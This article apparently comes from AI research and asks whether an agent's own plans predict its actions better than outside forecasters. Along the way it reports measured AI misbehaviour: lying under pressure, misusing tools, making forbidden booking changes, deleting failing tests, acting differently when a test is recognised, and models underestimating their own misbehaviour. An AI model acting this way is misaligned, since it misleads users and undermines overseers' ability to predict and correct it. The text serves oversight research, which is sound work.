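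Lower forecasts were more accurate in some evaluations and less accurate in others. When models could see the test materials, they underestimated their own rates by 33 points in the agentic misalignment scenarios, while their forecasts for agents in general were 18 points too low. But on forbidden changes in τ²-bench, their forecasts for themselves were 1 point too low and those for agents in general were 6 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the two kinds of forecast had nearly the same average error, 23 and 24 points.

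These figures also leave out cases where a model never misbehaved in any situation, because Blandfort and Pawar could not calculate a correlation for them. This removed five of the twelve models from the agentic misalignment results. If one of these models predicted that it would not misbehave, the prediction may have been correct.

The bias seems to arise because models tended to state a policy when asked "would you" but estimated a frequency when asked about a typical agent. In question-by-question comparisons, they answered exactly 0% for themselves and something higher for agents in general 27% of the time, and the reverse only 3% of the time. An agent's plan could therefore leave out a harmful step because the agent is describing how it ought to behave rather than predicting what it will do.

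### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models to predict how often they would say yes to various kinds of questions, using each model's measured rates as the correct answers. They then tested how well the models predicted their own bias towards saying yes on new topics. Self-prediction improved for all four, but the training also changed how they behaved. The correlation between Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts and its behaviour at the time rose from +0.76 before training to +0.85 after, but the forecasts it made after training correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training, at +0.95.

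An agent's developer would face the same problem after training the agent on its past runs. The developer should score both the agent's plans and the outside predictor's forecasts against new runs of the trained agent.

The gains were also narrow. In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But their scores for forecasting their own rates of behaviour barely changed, from +0.45 to +0.50 for Llama and from +0.23 to +0.24 for Qwen. Gemma's and DeepSeek's forecasts became slightly worse.

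Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. When a model reads a prompt, it may already be computing its answer, so training only has to teach it to report something about that answer. A rate over many situations isn't present in any one computation, so the model can only memorize it.

If this is right, an agent's next tool call should be easier to train for than a twenty-step plan, where most steps depend on results that don't exist yet. Ji and colleagues' large gains on single calls are consistent with this. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing their explanation by having a model write out its answer before making a forecast, much as an agent can draft its steps before writing a plan.

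## What a win or a tie for the plan would show

If the agent's plan predicts its steps better than every outside predictor does, the win could still have little to do with self-knowledge. A tie could also have several causes, and a tie takes more data to establish than a win.

### Other explanations for a win

The plan may win only because the outside predictors were weak. Ji and colleagues' agents, for example, beat only smaller models from their own families. An experimenter can test this explanation by adding a more capable predictor, or by having the agent and a predictor forecast each other and then subtracting general forecasting skill.

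The agent's plan may have won because it used the same phrases as the agent's tool calls. Yes-or-no questions that a program can answer from the log remove that advantage. If the plan was in the agent's context, it may also have steered the agent, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a plan written in a separate branch, outside that context.

It is harder to rule out that the agent has stored a fact about its own habits. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reports "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If its training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could reach the same conclusion from the same data. A coding agent might similarly have learned that it tends to run the tests before editing. An outside predictor trained on enough of the agent's past trajectories can learn this too, and should then predict the agent's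 steps as well as the plan does.

Changing the agent's behaviour is a further check, because a fact the agent has stored about itself may then be out of date. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old. But training that changes a habit might also update what the model has stored about that habit. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and others acknowledge this possibility in their experiment on how GPT-4o weighs different factors in its choices.

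A cleaner test would change the behaviour without any training. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for the decision to call a tool. They averaged a model's activations over cases where it called a tool, subtracted the average over cases where it didn't, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked. With reasoning switched on, the strongest setting changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task didn't change any decisions.

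An experimenter could apply the same change to the agent both while it forecasts and while it works. A forecast based on a stored fact about the agent's habits would stay the same, whereas one that draws on the agent's current computation should change along with its behaviour. The change might also make the agent mention tools more often regardless of the question, so the experimenter should ask it to forecast a different agent's steps too. The result would count as evidence of self-knowledge only if the agent's forecasts about itself shifted more than its forecasts about the other agent.

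### Self-simulation

If all these explanations fail, self-simulation remains. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". They suggest that the model might first work out that it would write "Fuji", and then extract the "u" in later layers. This is speculation, but it would explain why models could predict short answers but failed on stories and film reviews.

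Bai and colleagues' forked copies run a similar simulation observably, since each copy makes a tool call that the software reads. One step is fairly easy to simulate this way, but for a whole plan the model would have to simulate each action, guess its result and continue from there.

Researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations, to get some idea of how far ahead the model has worked out its actions before it starts to write. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied probes to gpt-oss-20b. From activations after the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted its next action 66.5% of the time. From activations before the reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases and the next seven in 3.8%. Random guessing among four actions would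 get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time, so those earlier activations did contain some information about later steps, but not much.

Self-simulation should therefore give an agent an advantage mainly on its first few steps. A stored fact such as "I run the tests before submitting" could help just as much at step 30. Scoring early and late steps separately would help distinguish self-simulation from stored facts, especially if the agent has to plan without written reasoning.

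### The resemblance objection

One objection to Binder and colleagues' interpretation is that their experiment may detect only that a model resembles itself. If a statistician splits a dataset into two random halves and fits a linear regression and a logistic regression to each, the two linear regressions may well agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a logistic regression. That agreement wouldn't be evidence that linear regression can introspect.

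Resemblance alone doesn't explain the results, because it should also have helped the untrained models, which barely beat the most-common-answer baseline, if at all. A sceptic could argue that training only taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked". They would then be answering "What is the second letter of the next country?", which tests whether a model can do two steps of reasoning without writing anything down.

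But the list of countries has no correct continuation. A model that ignores the hypothetical still has to come up with the country it would name, and another model that does the same will come up with a different one. Binder and colleagues define introspection functionally, by what the model can report and not by how it does so. A model that meets this definition has privileged access even if it succeeds by resembling itself.

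This result is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to consult the agent or another model, but it doesn't show that the agent has any concept of itself. Including a sibling model among the outside predictors helps test whether resemblance to the agent explains the plan's advantage.

Some definitions of privileged access exclude self-simulation. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the outside model the same training and inference resources as the target, along with access to the target's inputs and outputs, so it can run the same simulations. By contrast, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, limit the outside observer to the model's input and output texts.

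The more useful definition depends on what the agent's overseer can do. A developer who can run copies of the agent gains little from a plan that the agent wrote by simulating its first four steps, because a copy could take those steps. A customer who sees only the conversation can't run copies, and might learn something from the plan.

### What a win would leave open

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. The first requirement rules out any test that a model can pass using cues in the input. To meet the second, the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I got this answer by guessing", and base its report on that.

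Singh and colleagues found that a well-known type of experiment doesn't even establish privileged access. Ji-An and others had shown Llama models short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, with labels calculated from the models' own activations. The models learned from these examples to predict the labels of new descriptions, which looked like knowledge of their internal states. In one version, a classifier trained to recognise unethical actions produced the labels. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training that classifier, so its output still depended on the models' activations but no longer on ethics. The models' accuracy then dropped almost to that of always giving the most common label.

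In the other version, the labels came from the main directions in which the activations varied. As with the facts about capital cities, a simple classifier that saw only the unprocessed words did at least as well as the model, so the model could have produced its apparent reports about itself from the text alone.

Aoki and colleagues removed such cues from a related test, which asked whether models could control their activations. Four open models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations, without knowing what it measured. On one dataset, the activations shifted in the same direction whether the score rewarded that shift, rewarded the opposite or was random. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

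A win for the plan over well-informed outside predictors would be evidence of privileged access, but not of second-order computation. Self-simulation involves only privileged access, because the model computes what it would do and reports the result without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too large. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in their sense.

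Singh and colleagues' experiment on tampering shows how such a rule could be mistaken for introspection. Earlier work had found that models could sometimes detect when researchers added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues included trials where the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as tampering with their activations too, and they couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart even when "manipulation of the text" was one of the options. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

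An agent that writes "I will probably get stuck on this bug" could likewise be reacting to an unusual bug report. To check, the experimenter could compare strange-looking bugs that the agent usually fixes with ordinary-looking ones that it usually doesn't. Singh and colleagues would also look for signs that the model uses the information elsewhere, for instance by hedging or changing its approach. If the agent predicts it will get stuck and then asks for help early, that is better evidence than the prediction alone.

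### Establishing a tie

A test that finds no significant difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they tied. When Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models, the interval for the difference in self-reports ran from −0.12 to +0.17. They call this a null result rather than evidence of equivalence. In the invented test, the interval for the gap between the plan and model B was even less conclusive, at −3 to +19 points.

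To claim a tie, the experimenter should decide in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, such as 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. If the forecasters disagreed as often as they did in the invented test, this would take about 700 split questions even if their scores came out equal. Equally accurate forecasters can still score differently by chance, so an 80% chance of establishing a tie between them would take about 1,900 questions, or nearly 1,300 tasks. Detecting a real 5-point gap would take fewer questions, about 1,400.

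Two forecasters can also tie when both know something about the agent. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and trained GPT-4o to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. Both had learned something about Llama, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues' self-trained and cross-trained models also tied. In such cases, the agent may have some private information, but another forecaster can learn just as much from the record of its behaviour.

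### Why the plan might tie

A tie may mean that there was nothing specific to the agent to know, in which case the model-specific share would be low. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a high share, about 0.97, for agents breaking an airline's policy. A tie there would be much stronger evidence against self-knowledge than a tie on knowledge questions, where the share was about 0.04.

If the share is high, the agent may have the relevant information without putting it in the plan. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the first word of the response, and the probes predicted the response's length well. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length, base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. But the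 probes were trained for this task and the models weren't, which may explain part of the difference.

Decisions about whether to call a tool can be detected just as early. Given a case where the model would call a tool and one where it wouldn't, Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning that followed wasn't always a reliable guide to the decision. One model, asked to play a song when its only tool set the volume, correctly declined. After the researchers pushed its activations towards calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

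A successful probe isn't enough to show that an agent has private knowledge of its plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning. The paper counts something as a plan only if the model's representation of the future output helps to cause that output. Esakkiraja and colleagues provide evidence of this kind by changing the activations. Their probes' success may still depend heavily on information that is also in the prompt, because a reader can often tell from the request and the list of tools whether a tool will be useful.

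An experimenter could look for unreported knowledge in an agent by training three classifiers to predict its steps: one from the agent's activations just before it writes the plan, one from a different model's activations on the same text, and one from the text alone. If the first classifier predicts the steps better than the other two and better than the plan, the agent probably has information that it isn't reporting. Training it to report its own steps might then help.

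An agent may also hold back information because of how the experimenter asks. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations to models and asked which would produce more of a behaviour, the answers correlated with the models' actual behaviour at +0.22. The correlation was only +0.04 when they asked directly about rates. Claude Sonnet 5 refused one question about misusing tools with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on.

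However, the information the models held back seems to have been mostly general knowledge. For tool misuse, asking which situation was worse raised the correlation from zero to +0.21, but asking directly about AI agents in general did slightly better, at +0.26. Blandfort and Pawar also had models report how many items on a list applied to them without identifying which ones, a method survey researchers use to get embarrassing admissions. This revealed nothing that direct questions had missed.

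The remaining possibility is that the agent doesn't have the knowledge. This is the best explanation if the model-specific share is high, the interval is narrow, different ways of asking give the same result, and the agent's activations predict its steps no better than the text does. We still can't be certain, because a better probe might find the knowledge. The agent is also quite likely to lack it for late steps, because they depend on results it hasn't seen.

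### When past trajectories predict better

If a predictor with access to past trajectories forecasts the agent's steps better than the plan does, an overseer should usually rely on the predictor. The plan can still guide the agent, but it adds little as a forecast unless it improves the predictor's forecasts.

Records contain what the agent did, including things it would be unlikely to put in a plan. Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, had its largest advantage over models reading their own records in the evaluation of lying under pressure. Its forecasts correlated with the models' behaviour at +0.66, while the models' own forecasts correlated at +0.21. For misuse of tools, the correlations were +0.35 and +0.20.

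The analyst did worse than the models themselves on forbidden changes to airline bookings, with a correlation of −0.12 against their +0.15, though each correlation comes from only seven situations. Combining sources may not help much. Blandfort and Pawar trained a system to combine models' self-predictions with other models' behaviour, and it mostly did about as well as the better source for each evaluation.

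A short record can miss rare actions. If an agent deletes a failing test in 2% of its tasks, there is a 67% chance that 20 past tasks contain no example. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 150 tasks. Logs also go out of date when the developer updates the agent, and logs from tests may be misleading if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. For a new agent with no record, Blandfort and Pawar recommend looking at how a similar model has behaved, or asking the model about AI agents in general.

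The agent could also read its own record before planning. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a system that can look up its past behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection. The agent's plans might then match the predictor's forecasts, and the user would have a more accurate plan to approve.

| Outcome | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The plan beats only weaker or less informed predictors | Those predictors missed something | Add a stronger model, a sibling and past trajectories |
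| The plan wins in context but ties in a separate branch | The plan steers the agent | Give the agent another model's plan |
| A separate-branch plan beats every predictor, including a sibling and one trained on trajectories | Privileged access on a functional definition | Score early and late steps separately, and change the agent's behaviour |
| No significant difference, with a wide interval | No conclusion | Add tasks |
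| A tie with a narrow interval and a low model-specific share | There was little for the agent to know about itself | Choose tasks on which agents differ consistently |
| A tie with a narrow interval and a high model-specific share | The plan is no better a guide than an outside forecast | Ask in other ways, and compare probes with text-only classifiers |
| The plan loses to a predictor with past trajectories | The record is the better guide on similar tasks | Test both on new kinds of task and after updates |
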